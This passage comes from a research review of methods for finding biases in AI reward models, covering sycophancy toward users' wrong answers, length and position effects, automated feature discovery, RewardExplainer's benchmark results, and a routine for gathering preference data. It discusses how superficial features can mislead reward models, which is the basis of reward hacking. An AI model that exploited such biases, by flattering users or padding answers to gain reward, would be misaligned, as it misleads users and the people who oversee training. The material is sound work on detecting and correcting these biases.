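In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran that test and several others on four recent reward models and an older one based on DeBERTa.

| Feature | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user | The user suggests a wrong answer to a question that the reward model had ranked correctly | The models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases |
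| Stated uncertainty | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average |
| Length | Make a correct maths answer longer | The older model favoured the longer answer, while several recent ones penalised it |
| Position | Move the correct answer within a list of options | Results varied by 2% to 28% between positions |
| Writing style | Compare rewards with how typical each answer is of ten language models | Correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models |

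Earlier work had documented the first three biases, and Fein and colleagues describe the last two as new for reward models. They chose all five features themselves, so the study shows how much a good list can uncover but offers no method for finding features missing from the list.

The results on length also show a risk in correcting listed features one at a time. Developers had curated the newer models' training data to remove the preference for long answers, and some of these models now favour short wrong answers over long correct ones. Fein and colleagues warn that a correction can redirect a bias to a related feature, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues the same.

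A fixed list can still be useful. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from predefined attributes such as length and confidence, and its software selects which ones to correct for each new dataset. Across five reward models, average accuracy on three tests rose by 6.9 to 18.0 percentage points. But the software would not correct a preference for something missing from the list, such as goblins.

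### Language models that propose features

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), a language model reads sampled answers with their rewards and suggests features that the high-scoring ones share. Other models then add or remove each feature to make counterfactual examples. A feature counts as a bias if the reward model favours it and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours it. The language model then writes variations on the most promising suggestions, and the process repeats.

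They applied the method to Skywork-V2-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time. The method produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of 20 conversation topics, and 10 of the 17 passed a strict test on new prompts. One was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about politics, which nobody would have been likely to list. The search found it by chance, after a typo in one sampled answer led the language model to suggest spelling mistakes, then repeated words, then extra spaces. The reward model gave lower scores for the first two but higher scores for the third.

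In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a language model to get better at suggesting features that might explain a reward model's scores. The language model receives two answers, along with which one scored higher, and describes possible reasons for the difference. Another model adds each suggested feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A suggestion passes if adding the feature raises the reward and removing it lowers the reward. The researchers then train the language model to favour suggestions that pass.

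Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained model's suggestions passed in both directions. The rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for an earlier method restricted to a fixed list of attributes. Training on the results of the edits helped, but more than half of the suggestions still failed.

RewardExplainer examined 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six suspected biases: padding, polished language, repeating the user's details, broadening the scope, assertive wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. He et al. then used biases found this way to make new training pairs. They left the better answer unchanged and added a suspect feature to the worse one, so that the reward model would learn to ignore that feature. The table shows accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial features mislead a reward model.

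| Reward model | Before | After training on general pairs | After training on as many targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |

The tests of Crome and REFORM did not include this equal-sized comparison with ordinary pairs. For the first two models, general pairs provided more than half of the improvement, and targeting added another 3.1 and 2.5 points. The 0.4-point advantage for the Skywork model is too small to mean much. The general pairs came from a curated dataset, so the table does not measure an advantage over passive data. GPT-4o wrote the targeted changes, and no people judged the resulting pairs.

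### Do these methods escape a fixed list?

Language models can suggest features that one researcher would not have thought of, as the triple spaces show. Otherwise they mostly make the list of features longer, because they can suggest only what the sampled answers bring to mind. Wang and colleagues tested this by planting artificial preferences in a reward model, such as a preference for bullet points. The language model usually identified the planted feature when some of the sampled answers had it and others did not, but did much worse when almost all or almost none of them had it. Repeated variation can extend the search somewhat, but the researchers wrote the 20 topics by hand, so the search still depended partly on a fixed list, now of topics rather than features.

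Editing a single answer and scoring it again has another limit. It can test the effect of an added space or a confident phrase, but not an offer that becomes annoying after eight turns or code that causes damage only when someone runs it.

More importantly, both methods look for features that affect the reward. An unvaried feature often causes the opposite problem, because people care about it and the reward model ignores it. If the reward model ignores whether code can destroy data, that feature will never explain why one answer scored higher than another. To find such features, a developer should start with the human choices that the reward model predicts badly and ask a language model what they have in common. The features that Movva and colleagues extract from preference data could serve the same purpose. Both approaches still require data that compares answers differing in the missing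 feature.

People also have to decide which of the discovered preferences are mistakes. RewardExplainer lists a preference for precise-looking uncertainty as a suspected bias, while Fein and colleagues criticise reward models for penalising honest doubt. A reward model should favour an answer that says "80–90% confident" if that figure is well calibrated, but not if it merely sounds impressive.

### From a discovered feature to a proposed scenario

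A developer can combine these sources in a repeating routine:

1. Look for candidate features in real use. Search for complaints and worsening moods, audit replayed conversations together with their tool calls, and pay people to find confident mistakes. Add suggestions from a language model.
2. Check that people care about each feature by having them judge counterfactual examples. If people prefer one version 75% of the time, about 30 judgements give an 80% chance of detecting the preference. If they prefer it 60% of the time, this takes about 200.
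3. Find out whether the feature is missing from the generator, from the reward model, or only in combination with something else.
4. Add the feature where it is missing, and vary it independently of the others. Show judges enough of the situation to notice it, such as several turns of a conversation or the result of running the code.
5. Use a selection rule to propose scenarios from the extended generator, and refit the reward model to the old and new answers together.
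6. After the next release, examine a new random sample of real use for features that are still missing.

The Excel macro complaint shows why the combinations in step 3 matter. A developer who responded to it alone might teach the reward model to favour asking before acting, and so encourage the repeated offers that annoyed the other user. The generator should therefore also vary whether the request is ambiguous and whether the action is hard to undo. This gives four kinds of scenario, each with one answer that asks first and one that acts immediately.

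A first test of all four combinations, at 30 judgements each, would take 120 judgements. People will probably want the assistant to ask first when the request is ambiguous and the action is destructive, and to act when the request is clear and the action is harmless. If the first answers confirm this, the selection rule can assign most of the remaining judgements to clear requests for destructive actions and ambiguous requests for harmless ones.
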